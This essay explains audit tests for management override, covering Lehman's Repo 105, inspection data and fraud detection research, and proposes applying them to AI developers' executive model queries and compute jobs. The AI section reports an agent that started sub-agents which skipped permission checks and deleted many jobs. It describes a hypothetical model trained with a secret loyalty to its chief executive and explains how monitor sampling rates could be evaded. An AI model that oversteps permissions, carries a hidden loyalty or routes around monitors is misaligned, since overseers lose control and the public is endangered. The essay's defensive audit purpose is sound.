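In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash. (A version that used shares required $108, and the figures below include it.) Lehman relied on the larger margin to treat the transaction as a sale under a US accounting rule, SFAS 140. The bonds left its balance sheet, and it recorded no debt for the cash, although it had agreed to buy the bonds back. It used the cash to pay off other debts. After the new quarter began, it borrowed again, repaid the cash and took the bonds back, usually seven to ten days after the transfer.

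Investors were watching Lehman's net leverage, which is its assets, after certain deductions, divided by its tangible equity (roughly, the owners' stake). Valukas illustrates the effect with a simplified balance sheet. In both of the right-hand columns below, Lehman raises $50 billion and uses it to repay other debts:

| $ billion | Before | Ordinary repos | Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 800 | 800 | 750 |
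| Deduction for loans made against collateral | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Net assets | 450 | 450 | 400 |
| Equity | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Net leverage | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 |

At a leverage ratio of 16.7, a 6 per cent fall in the value of net assets would wipe out the equity. With Repo 105, Lehman appears able to survive a fall of almost 7 per cent, although it still has to buy back the $50 billion of bonds and bear any loss on them.

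The actual amounts were of similar size:

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 38.6 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's net leverage did fall between November and May. Without Repo 105, it would have dropped by 3.9, almost the same as the reported 4.0, but the transactions concealed how high it remained. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, wrote in its papers that an item was usually material if it moved net leverage by 0.1. Repo 105 lowered it by 1.7 to 1.9.

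Transactions can qualify as unusual because of their size, timing or nature, even if they are part of a company's normal business. Lehman could have argued that repos were part of its normal business and that it had been using Repo 105 since about 2001, but companies rarely accounted for a repo as a sale. An auditor who looked at a single Repo 105 might have seen little of interest. Daily totals would have shown the jump at quarter-end, and the auditor could have compiled them from the ledger because Lehman's staff booked these transactions by hand.

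The questions in the present AS 2401 would have brought out most of what Valukas found:

| Question for the auditor | Valukas's finding |
|---|---|
| Do the terms fit the stated purpose? | Some witnesses said the purpose was short-term funding, but Lehman could have raised it more cheaply through ordinary repos with the same securities |
| Did Lehman follow its own approval rules? | It exceeded its $25 billion limit by about $25 billion at two quarter-ends in 2008 |
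| Is the form needlessly complex? | US units sent securities to a London subsidiary, because Lehman could not find a US law firm to support treating the transfers as sales |
| Is there economic substance? | Lehman increased its use just before quarter-end and soon reversed the transactions |
| Do the transactions help to meet a target? | Trading divisions used them to meet balance sheet targets that senior managers had set |
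| Does the accounting matter more than the economics? | Martin Kelly, the global financial controller, believed that shrinking the balance sheet was the only motive |
| Did management discuss them with the board? | The directors did not know about them |

Asking about the other parties' finances or hidden family ties would have added little. These parties had already handed over the cash, and they were largely the same institutions that dealt with Lehman in ordinary repos.

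The comparison with ordinary repos is the most useful of these findings for an auditor, because it needs only prices and contracts. Valukas also had internal emails that an auditor might never see. In February 2008, the head of one trading group asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions through Repo 105 or outright sales and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." This suggests that the bank was not using Repo 105 to get cheap funding.

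Nobody applied this exact list to Lehman, because paragraph .66A did not exist until 2014. Of the three quarter-ends in the table, only November 2007 was also a financial year-end and so came under a full audit. Auditors perform a more limited review for the other two. According to Valukas, Ernst & Young knew about the Repo 105 programme, so finding the transactions was not the main difficulty.

Valukas left open whether the transactions complied with SFAS 140. He concluded that Lehman's reports could be misleading even if the transactions complied, because Lehman never disclosed the practice. Instead, the notes to its accounts stated that it treated repos as financing. An auditor could have found the contradiction by comparing those notes with Lehman's internal accounting manual. Paragraph .67A now requires auditors to evaluate the disclosure as well as the accounting.

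He found "colorable" claims against the former chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three former chief financial officers for breach of duty, and against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. This meant he saw enough evidence to support bringing the claims, but a court would still have had to hear the defence and decide who was liable. Fuld's lawyer said that Fuld did not know what the transactions were, according to Marketplace's *Lehman execs manipulated data* (2010).

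### When the person who approves is under test

Checking authorization works well against subordinates. If the oven company's policy requires the finance chief to approve any sale with unusual payment terms, and a sales manager has signed one himself, the missing approval tells the auditor something. For the December sale, the finance chief's signature will be there. It proves that she agreed to the deal, which nobody doubted. (A chief executive's approval of their own unusual compute job would have the same weakness.)

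At Lehman, the authorization check would have found a breach, because the bank exceeded its own limit. But senior managers had set that limit and could change it. In January 2008, an employee asked to raise the Repo 105 part of the limit from $20 billion to $23 billion. If management had raised the overall limit to $55 billion, every transaction in the table would have been within policy, but the reported leverage would have been just as misleading.

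Other Lehman rules required staff to keep the amount of Repo 105 outstanding during the month at about 80 per cent of the month-end figure, and limited month-end use to 120 per cent of the daily average. Edward Grieb, a former financial controller, told Valukas that the rules were meant to ensure "a legitimate business purpose". Lehman did not follow them, but compliance would have proved little, because using an expensive form of borrowing all month doesn't give it a purpose. It does make the jump at quarter-end less noticeable, and Valukas suspected that this was the reason for the limits. But banks limit many legitimate activities, so a cap is not suspicious in itself.

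An approval is better evidence if the person who gave it knew all the terms and does not report to the executive behind the deal. The IAASB says auditors who suspect fraud should ordinarily raise it with managers at least one level above the people who seem to be involved. By the same principle, an auditor would look for the chief executive's approval of the finance chief's deals and the board's approval of the chief executive's. If the finance chief tells the oven company's directors about a $300,000 sale but not about her promise, they have not approved the deal she actually made. The auditor would learn more by checking in February whether the distributor has paid and still has the ovens.

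## How often the procedures are done badly and what they detect

Auditors can miss a fraud whether they do the required tests badly or well. Regulators can read an audit firm's files to see whether its staff did the work, so there is a good deal of evidence about bad testing. It is much harder to find out how many frauds good testing detects or prevents.

### What inspectors find in the files

The PCAOB inspects a selection of finished audits every year. In January 2025 its staff reported that they were still finding many deficiencies in journal entry testing, and they listed five that were common at firms that audit smaller public companies. Some auditors never learned how the company prepared its accounts and controlled its entries. Some did not choose entries with fraud in mind, and some did not check that their list of entries was complete. Some set criteria for suspicious entries but,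 without a good reason, tested few or none of the entries that met them. Others could not justify their criteria, including how they had considered manual and automated entries.

The staff give no rates for these failures, but the PCAOB publishes rates for audits of broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its *Annual Report on the Interim Inspection Program* (2025) reports that inspectors reviewed 102 of these audits in 2024 and found deficient journal entry testing in 18 (18 per cent), compared with 8 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2022. The mix of audit firms inspected changes every year, so these figures don't establish a trend.

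A few auditors did no journal entry testing at all. Others read through a list of all the entries but selected none to examine. At the oven company, such an auditor would have read past the invented $150,000 sale among 12,000 other lines. Still others selected entries that met their fraud criteria but did not look at the supporting documents, as if they had picked out the invented sale and never asked for the delivery note.

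The PCAOB inspected another 103 broker-dealer audits in 2025. Journal entries were again among the three areas with the most deficiencies, according to a law firm's summary, King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). Some auditors had not considered fraud risks when choosing entries to test. The share of these audits with a fault of any kind fell from more than 75 per cent to 66 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

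There are no equally direct figures for the other two override tests. For unusual transactions, the closest figure is for audit work on related parties, where inspectors found deficiencies in 10 of the 28 broker-dealer audits they checked in 2024. One auditor had not evaluated whether the client's affiliates could pay a large balance they owed, which an auditor should also check for the oven company's distributor. For estimates, inspectors report failures across all the work on this year's figures and don't separate out the retrospective review.

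### Why inspected audits are not typical

Inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky. They reviewed 102 broker-dealer audits in 2024 and chose 96 of them for features such as the broker-dealer's size, whether it held customers' money, or a recent change of auditor. They picked the other six at random to keep the selection unpredictable.

Inspection results can overstate how often audits are done badly if inspectors review mostly risky ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 audits are risky, and that auditors do 40 per cent of the risky audits and 10 per cent of the other 800 badly. There would be 160 bad audits, or 16 per cent. Inspectors who review 90 risky audits and 10 of the others should expect to find about 37 bad ones, or 37 per cent. Even if they judge every audit correctly, anyone who applies their rate to all audits will get more than double the true figure.

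The six randomly selected audits are too few to correct for this. Even if all six had been faultless, the failure rate among all broker-dealer audits could plausibly have been as high as 39 per cent, because at that rate six random audits would all be faultless about one time in twenty.

Inspectors can also miss bad work because they review only parts of each audit, so a clean result doesn't mean that the whole audit was sound. This problem affects the journal entry figures less than most, because inspectors covered that area in all 102 audits.

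An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. The oven company's auditor might skip testing the journal entries in a year when every entry was genuine. The PCAOB says its inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were right, because they see the auditor's files and the client's public filings but not the client's books. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' membership body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That is only partly reassuring, because a company corrects its accounts only after somebody has found the mistake.

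### The sudden improvement in 2025

For public companies, the figure that people quote most often is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, on the financial statements or on the company's internal controls. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest US firms:

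| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, large and small, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024 (*Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities*, 2025).

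Ernst & Young attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that better auditing explains all of the change. If the four firms had kept improving at their earlier pace, their combined rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the drop from 20 to 8 per cent. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff, and the firms may have found it easier to get inspectors' findings removed before publication. The last point is speculation, as the post notes, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

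The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation for the drop in the rate, but the drop could reflect either better audits or more lenient inspections. The calculation also assumes that inspectors drew the audits at random from the same pool each year. If they chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen with no change in the auditors' work or the inspectors' standards.

Regulators elsewhere have not seen the same improvement. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members about inspections of the six largest global networks of audit firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports at least one finding in 35 per cent of the listed-company audits in the 2025 survey, compared with 34 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2022. Regulators define findings differently, so the 35 per cent is not directly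 comparable with the US figures, but the rise is a reason for caution about the US results.

All these rates cover whole audits. A firm could have improved its work on revenue, the area that PCAOB inspectors review most often, and still be testing journal entries as badly as before.

### Penalties

Most deficiencies lead only to a comment in an inspection report, but the PCAOB or the SEC can bring disciplinary proceedings in more serious cases. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, an October 2022 statement by the SEC's accounting staff, cites several recent cases about fraud risks, including a June 2022 settled order against the audit firm CohnReznick. The SEC alleged in these cases that auditors had ignored warning signs and contradictory information and had not gathered enough evidence.

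The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* puts the median fine between January 2022 and July 2025 at $75,000 for a firm and $35,000 for an individual. A $75,000 fine would be significant for a practice with two partners but negligible for one of the four largest firms. These figures cover every kind of auditing violation, so we can't tell from them how often regulators punish a failure to test for override.

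### Who detects frauds first

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15 per cent, management reviews 13 per cent, and external auditors only 2 or 3 per cent.

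That last figure is weak evidence about the override tests, though people often quote it to show that audits are useless against fraud. The survey covers occupational fraud, in which people use their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Ninety per cent of the cases involved stealing or misusing assets, as when a manager invoices the company for work that nobody did. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements. An external auditor looks for misstatements large enough to matter to investors, and many of these thefts were far too small. The median loss was $104,000, and the frauds that external auditors found tended to be larger. The victims include charities, public bodies and private companies, some of which may have had no external audit.

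The overall percentage is compatible with very different results for financial statement fraud. Suppose external auditors first detected 20 per cent of the cases with false financial statements and 1.5 per cent of the rest. Their total would be

0.06 × 20% + 0.94 × 1.5% ≈ 2.6%.

If they detected none of the false financial statements and 2.8 per cent of the other cases, the total would again be about 2.6 per cent.

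*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. These cases are closer to the kind of fraud the tests are meant to detect. Auditors were the first to expose about one in ten, fewer than employees, journalists or industry regulators each did. But most of these frauds began before SAS 99 required US auditors to run the current tests.

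The same caution applies to figures on senior managers. Owners and executives committed 16 per cent of the frauds in the ACFE survey, whereas 89 per cent of the SEC fraud cases that the PCAOB cited in 2014 named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both. Neither percentage is the chance that a given executive will commit fraud. Most of the difference between them probably arises because the two sources cover different kinds of fraud. A warehouse worker can steal stock but can't easily falsify the company's accounts. The SEC also has good reason to name the chief executive and chief financial officer, because they sign the accounts.

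The survey suggests that frauds by owners and executives last longer than those by ordinary employees. They ran for a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for employee frauds. A fraud that runs for 23 months spans at least one year-end, so if the victim had an annual audit, the auditor usually had at least one chance to find it.

### Frauds that nobody finds

Surveys and court cases include only discovered frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to estimate the rest in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's former auditor. In 2002 all of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts were scrutinized much more closely than usual, so frauds that had already begun at those companies were more likely to come out.

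Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud, *p* the probability that a fraud comes to light in normal conditions, and *q* the probability under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then *Fp* among other auditors' clients and *Fq* among Andersen's former clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *F*:

*Fp* / *Fq* = *p*/*q*.

The researchers estimated this ratio at about one third. Since *q* is at most 1, *p* is at most one third, so at least two in three frauds would normally stay hidden. They also estimated that about 10 per cent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (95 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 14 per cent).

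The calculation assumes that *F* is the same in both groups. If Andersen's clients had already been committing fraud more often than other companies, more of their frauds would have emerged even without the extra scrutiny, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Securities fraud includes deceiving investors about a product or a lawsuit, as well as making false entries in a ledger. The probability *p* includes discovery by anyone, such as journalists or employees, so it does not measure how well auditors perform.

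### Frauds that never happen

Some managers may decide against a false entry because they expect the auditor to find it. Nobody records the frauds that managers considered and then dropped, so detection statistics leave out deterrence, which may be the tests' main benefit.

The following hypothetical figures compare two groups of companies. In each group, 100 finance chiefs would commit fraud if they thought it was safe:

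| | Tests deter nobody | Tests deter 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds committed | 100 | 40 |
| Auditors find first | 10 | 4 |
| Others find first | 40 | 16 |
| Nobody finds | 50 | 20 |
| Auditors' share of known frauds | 20% | 20% |

The tests prevented 60 frauds in one group and none in the other, but a survey would show the same 20 per cent share for auditors in both. Auditors also catch fewer frauds in the group where the tests prevented 60: 4, compared with 10 in the other group.

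This doesn't prove that the tests deter anyone. Measuring deterrence would require similar companies whose auditors did not run the tests, and hardly any exist because the rule applies to every audit. Comparing the years before and after SAS 99 doesn't solve the problem, because Congress also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. That act created the PCAOB and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, so any of these changes could have caused a fall in fraud.

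Detection is easier to study. Researchers could plant false entries in copies of real ledgers and count how many each audit team found, though the result would depend on how well the researchers disguised the entries, as it does with anomaly detection software. They could also follow companies whose auditors tested journal entries well or badly and see which companies later corrected their accounts. But inspectors deliberately choose risky clients, and companies with the worst accounts may also be the hardest to audit, so a difference in corrections might not be due to the testing. None of the inspection or survey figures above separates the effect of the override tests from that of the rest of the audit.

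### What a good test can still miss

The PCAOB warns in paragraph .12 of AS 2401 that procedures which work well against errors may not work against fraud. If a clerk accidentally types $51,000 for a $15,000 oven, the auditor will see the difference by comparing the ledger with the invoice. But a finance chief who invents a $150,000 sale can also make an invoice for that amount, so the auditor will find that the two match.

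In the ACFE survey, fraudsters created false paper documents in 39 per cent of cases and altered paper documents in 33 per cent. They created false journal entries in only 9 per cent, another sign that few of these frauds resemble WorldCom's.

Gathering more evidence, the usual remedy, helps less when people collude. Suppose an order, a delivery note and a customer's letter each have an even chance of exposing a false sale. If the three are independent, they will all fail only one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). But if the finance chief wrote the order, her warehouse manager signed the delivery note to match, and a friend at the customer sent a letter she dictated, all three documents repeat her account, and checking them all is little better than checking one. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $324,000 for frauds with three or more participants and $55,000 for frauds by one person, although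 this may be partly because larger frauds need more people.

Transactions that managers leave out of the records are even harder to detect. Suppose the oven company's finance chief secretly signs a guarantee that the company will repay a distributor's $500,000 bank loan if the distributor cannot. No money moves, so there is no journal entry to select. The auditor also has no earlier estimate to compare with the result, and cannot question the purpose of a deal that isn't in the records. The auditor would have to hear about it from someone else, such as the bank or an employee.

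Auditors can't solve these problems by treating every oddity as fraud. Paragraph .11 gives examples of warning signs with innocent explanations. Staff may have misfiled a missing contract, and an employee who reports a fraud may be mistaken or have a grudge.

### Have the tests become routine paperwork?

Some of the inspection findings support this charge. An auditor who sets fraud criteria, runs the search and files the results without examining any entries has produced the paperwork for a test without doing the test. In 2022, the SEC staff warned auditors not to treat the standards' examples as an exhaustive checklist, and not to respond to a fraud risk merely by enlarging their samples. The staff were also "deeply concerned" to hear that many auditors begin discussions of fraud by explaining what they are *not* required to do.

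PCAOB staff have themselves encouraged some of this by counting structured templates as good practice. A template would have helped the auditors who did no journal entry testing. It helps less with choosing which entries to test, because an auditor who fills in the same five boxes for every client may never ask why this particular finance chief needs another $100,000 of profit.

ISA 240 (Revised) responds to this criticism with two requirements that, if taken seriously, would prevent auditors from treating override testing as routine. Auditors must make their tests unpredictable, so repeating last year's tests unchanged does not comply. They must also treat the override tests as a minimum rather than the whole of the work.

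But both requirements depend on the auditor's judgement, so an auditor who wanted to do the minimum could explain in one sentence why nothing else was necessary and still have a defensible file. The revised standard is too new for inspection results to show how auditors will behave under it. US inspectors already find auditors failing to follow requirements that leave much less room for judgement, such as examining the support for an entry they have selected.

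Auditors should reconcile the list of entries to the ledger in the same way every year, because a manager gains nothing by knowing that they will do it properly. Predictable selection of entries is dangerous, because a manager can keep false entries out of the sample. HealthSouth's accountants did this by keeping their false additions below the auditors' threshold. An audit firm could therefore standardize how its staff obtain the records but vary how they search them.

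## Applying the tests to AI executives' model queries and compute jobs

The leaders of an AI developer can bypass their company's controls much as the oven company's finance chief can bypass hers. They decide who may use the most capable models, how staff train those models to behave, and which records staff keep. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such leaders could use the models to gain power illegitimately, in the extreme case over a country.

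An auditor could adapt the override tests to a developer's records of model queries and compute jobs. A model query is a request that a person, or software acting for that person, sends to an AI model. A compute job is a task that runs on the developer's processors, such as training, modifying or running a model. Either is executive-originated if a senior leader starts it or instructs a subordinate or AI agent to start it. This use of the tests is still a proposal, and the developer in the worked examples is hypothetical.

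### How leaders could misuse the models

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many helpers, who may refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace those helpers. The leaders of a developer might keep its best model to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre opponents who have only weaker ones. They might also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them while it appears to serve everybody. If a government or an army later adopted that model, it could obey those leaders in a crisis.

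Davidson says that in practice there are few effective checks on the chief executives of these companies. He puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a figure that includes coups by a head of state and that he calls "very made up". He also says an attempt from inside a company might never happen, because an executive may balk at anything so egregious, or might fail, because a secret loyalty may not spread to military systems as planned. As in accounting, the tests could go ahead without a better estimate of the risk, but without one it's hard to say how much a developer should spend on them.

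Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed an internal model it has no plans to release. Safety testing is a good reason to hold a model back, and neither case suggests misuse. But while only insiders can use a model, outsiders have little evidence of how insiders use it.

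Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers log dual-use work, meaning work that could serve legitimate or harmful ends, such as finding weaknesses in software. Someone would then check whether the work fits the official duties of the person doing it. They also want closer review of large compute jobs. In the interview, Davidson adds that monitoring large amounts of computing would help catch both human plotters and AI systems that act against their developer's wishes. For coups, he worries more about deployments that look legitimate than about unauthorized ones.

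A company could adopt all of this and still leave its chief executive in charge of the logs. An audit for override starts from the possibility that the person in charge of a control is bypassing it.

### What developers have published about logging

Logging means keeping a record of each query and answer, and monitoring means having people or software check those records for signs of trouble. A former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that outsiders should assume a developer cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says it can. The author wants developers, at a minimum, to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying.

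*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post on ai.rud.is, gives figures Anthropic has published on its use of AI to monitor internal traffic. One monitor reads every answer that involves extended reasoning from the common agent tools. Another reads 25 per cent of the significant actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. People then review about 50 cases a week.

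These rates greatly affect the chance of catching someone. If the monitor samples at random, it has a 99.7 per cent chance of reading at least one of 20 improper actions taken through a common coding agent (1 − 0.75²⁰). It has only an 18 per cent chance of reading at least one of 100 improper requests sent through the other route (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and it must still recognize that the request is improper. An executive who knew the rates would pick the second route, just as HealthSouth's accountants kept their entries below the auditors' threshold.

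According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of linked processors) that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a record.

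The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which is a different problem from stopping an executive who does so on purpose.

In its published safety roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything" by 1 January 2027. This means keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The roadmap does not mention executives. They may well count as insiders, but an auditor would need to know whether anyone can exempt an account from this monitoring and, if so, whether that person reports to the chief executive.

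Some of the relevant facts may never be public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists indicators of insider threat, including the number of people at each level of access and the state of monitoring and logging. The guide's indicators are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators, since a published list of gaps would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

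### Accounting for every processor-hour

An auditor of journal entries first checks that the list is complete, and compute jobs allow a similar check. A processor can work for at most 8,760 hours in a year. The hypothetical developer has 100,000 processors, so the auditor can compare its records with a total that nobody can change by editing a log:

| | Million processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Available in the year | 876 |
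| Explained by job records | 790 |
| Recorded as idle | 70 |
| Unexplained | 16 |

The gap is 1.8 per cent, which looks like the sort of difference an auditor might ignore. Suppose each processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The missing hours would then be enough for

16,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

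Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Developers now use far more to train their largest models, so the gap may be too small to hide one of those training runs, but it could still hide the training of a capable model. The same amount of computing could instead keep about 1,800 processors running all year. If a copy of an existing model needs eight processors, that is enough to run about 228 copies continuously without a record.

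The gap may also have an ordinary explanation. If 4,000 of the processors arrived in late June, about 17 million processor-hours were unavailable, which is more than the whole gap. The auditor can check delivery notes and installation dates, and then count the hours lost to repairs and power cuts in the same way.

Someone could hide a job by recording its hours as idle, and the totals would still agree. Auditors can check for this using electricity meters. Suppose a busy processor draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. Sixteen million hours falsely recorded as idle would add 9.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 1.7 per cent, to the year's consumption, which the company could attribute to heavier workloads. But the racks that held those processors would have drawn seven times as much power as idle racks should. The auditor should therefore compare each rack's meter readings with its job records hour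 by hour, rather than comparing annual totals.

The calculation covers only processors that the auditor knows about. If the chief executive has someone rent another 5,000 from a cloud provider, the developer's own 876 million hours can still reconcile. Someone has to pay for the rented processors, and the payment should appear in the ledger, so the auditor should build the list of processors from purchase invoices, leases and cloud bills instead of accepting one from the computing team.

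### Checking that the query log is complete

Auditors have no equally simple physical total to check queries against. A one-line question and a request to analyse a 300-page contract take very different amounts of processing, and a server answers many people at once. An auditor could estimate how much text the company's servers should have produced in a year, but the error in that estimate would be far larger than all the text produced for one executive.

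Sequence numbers help reveal deleted queries, as they do with journal entries, if every query passes through one gateway that numbers it before anyone can delete it. The auditor can also send harmless test queries without warning and check that they all reach the log. If the log omits 3 per cent of queries at random, the chance that 100 test queries all appear is about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a full set is fairly good evidence that the log omits less than 3 per cent at random. To detect a filter that drops only the chief executive's queries, the auditor has to send test queries from the chief executive's own account and devices.

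Test queries would also have revealed a fault that lasted nearly a year at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback contractors. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is, so anyone who counted the flags would have found none and might have taken that as a good sign. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could review them later, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. Auditors should therefore ask a developer to store queries separately from the results of its software's checks on them.

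Anthropic has also begun to sign the text that its models produce internally. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the purpose is to tie each output to a specific set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This could expose an answer from a secretly altered model. An auditor could also search for signed answers with no matching query in the log, although a signature doesn't identify who made the query.

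Outsiders have started to ask about completeness too. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and found three security incidents, a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Readers would need to know what the runs covered to judge a claim that there were no others.

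### Choosing queries and jobs to examine

On a Friday evening in March, the hypothetical developer's chief executive asks his chief of staff to start a job called "customer-support tuning", which trains an existing model further. The forecast in the request is 10,000 processor-hours, but the job uses 42,000, keeping 1,000 processors busy until Sunday afternoon. The new version goes into a folder that only three people can open, and nobody adds it to the company's list of models.

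The job accounts for 0.005 per cent of the year's processor-hours, and the completeness check gives no reason to suspect it, because the hours are all in the records. To find it, the auditor needs selection criteria. Most of those for journal entries have a counterpart:

| False journal entries | Compute jobs | Model queries |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom-used accounts | Output stored where few people can see it | Use of a model that the company has not released |
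| People who do not usually make entries | Training jobs from outside the research teams | Dual-use work from someone with no such duties |
| End of the period | Shortly before a model's release | Shortly before a board vote on control of the company |
| Little or no explanation | A vague or missing purpose | Safeguards switched off without a recorded reason |

The test for round amounts doesn't carry over to compute jobs, because engineers routinely ask for round numbers of processors, such as 1,000. The test for weekend activity is nearly useless too, because researchers like to start long jobs on a Friday and let them run through the weekend.

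As with journal entries, most of the queries and jobs that any filter flags will be legitimate, so the auditor needs criteria that fit this company. Suppose it runs two million jobs a year, of which 3,000 change a model that customers may later use, and people outside the research teams started 25 of those 3,000. An auditor can examine all 25, including the chief of staff's.

To examine the job, the auditor opens its settings, its training data and the resulting model. The data contains 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of real support conversations and 16 billion tokens of generated conversations in which the assistant puts the chief executive's wishes ahead of other users'. The chief of staff says she never opened the data. Without it, the auditor would have had only the job's name, which was only partly accurate.

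A search of jobs and queries can miss a change in a model's standing instructions, the text it receives before every conversation. Such a change takes almost no computing and can affect every user at once. In the AXRP interview, Davidson alleges that Elon Musk altered the instructions of Grok, his company's chatbot, to make it promote political views he likes. The oven company's warranty setting could be missed in the same way. The auditor has to review who changed the setting, because each answer produced under it may look ordinary.

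### Comparing purposes and forecasts with results

A retrospective review needs an earlier statement to compare with what happened. For a compute job, this could be the purpose and the forecast on the request form. Six months after the March job, the auditor looks at four training or testing jobs that came from the chief executive's office:

| Stated purpose | Forecast (processor-hours) | Used | What the auditor found in September |
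|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of board papers | 500 | 450 | A tool in daily use |
| Customer-support tuning | 10,000 | 42,000 | No support product |
| Safety evaluation | 8,000 | 9,500 | A finished evaluation |
| Demonstration for investors | 3,000 | 2,900 | A demonstration given in July |

The support job is the obvious outlier, but researchers often misjudge how long a job will take. If one in twenty honest training jobs uses four times its forecast, 150 of the company's 3,000 will do so every year. A missing product is also weak evidence, because many experiments fail.

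The auditor can learn more by splitting the overrun into its causes, as with the warranty repairs. The forecast allowed 2,000 processor-hours for each billion tokens of training data, and the job used 42,000 hours on 21 billion tokens, which is the same rate. A crash or slow hardware would have raised that rate, so the whole overrun came from 16 billion tokens that the request did not mention. The auditor then has to find out who added them and when.

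A more careful executive would have forecast 42,000 hours, and the figures would have matched. He could also have written "research" as the purpose, which would fit almost any result. The comparison is useful only if a developer makes people state a specific purpose before a job starts and prevents them from editing it later.

The comparison mostly fails for queries. Nobody forecasts the outcome of asking a model a question, and an executive who had to write down a purpose for each of 50 queries a day would soon paste in the same phrase. Asking for a purpose would be more reasonable when a leader gains access to an unreleased model or has its safeguards removed. If he says he needs it to prepare for a negotiation in May, the auditor can check in June whether the negotiation took place and whether he still has the access.

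### Reviewing the purpose of unusual jobs

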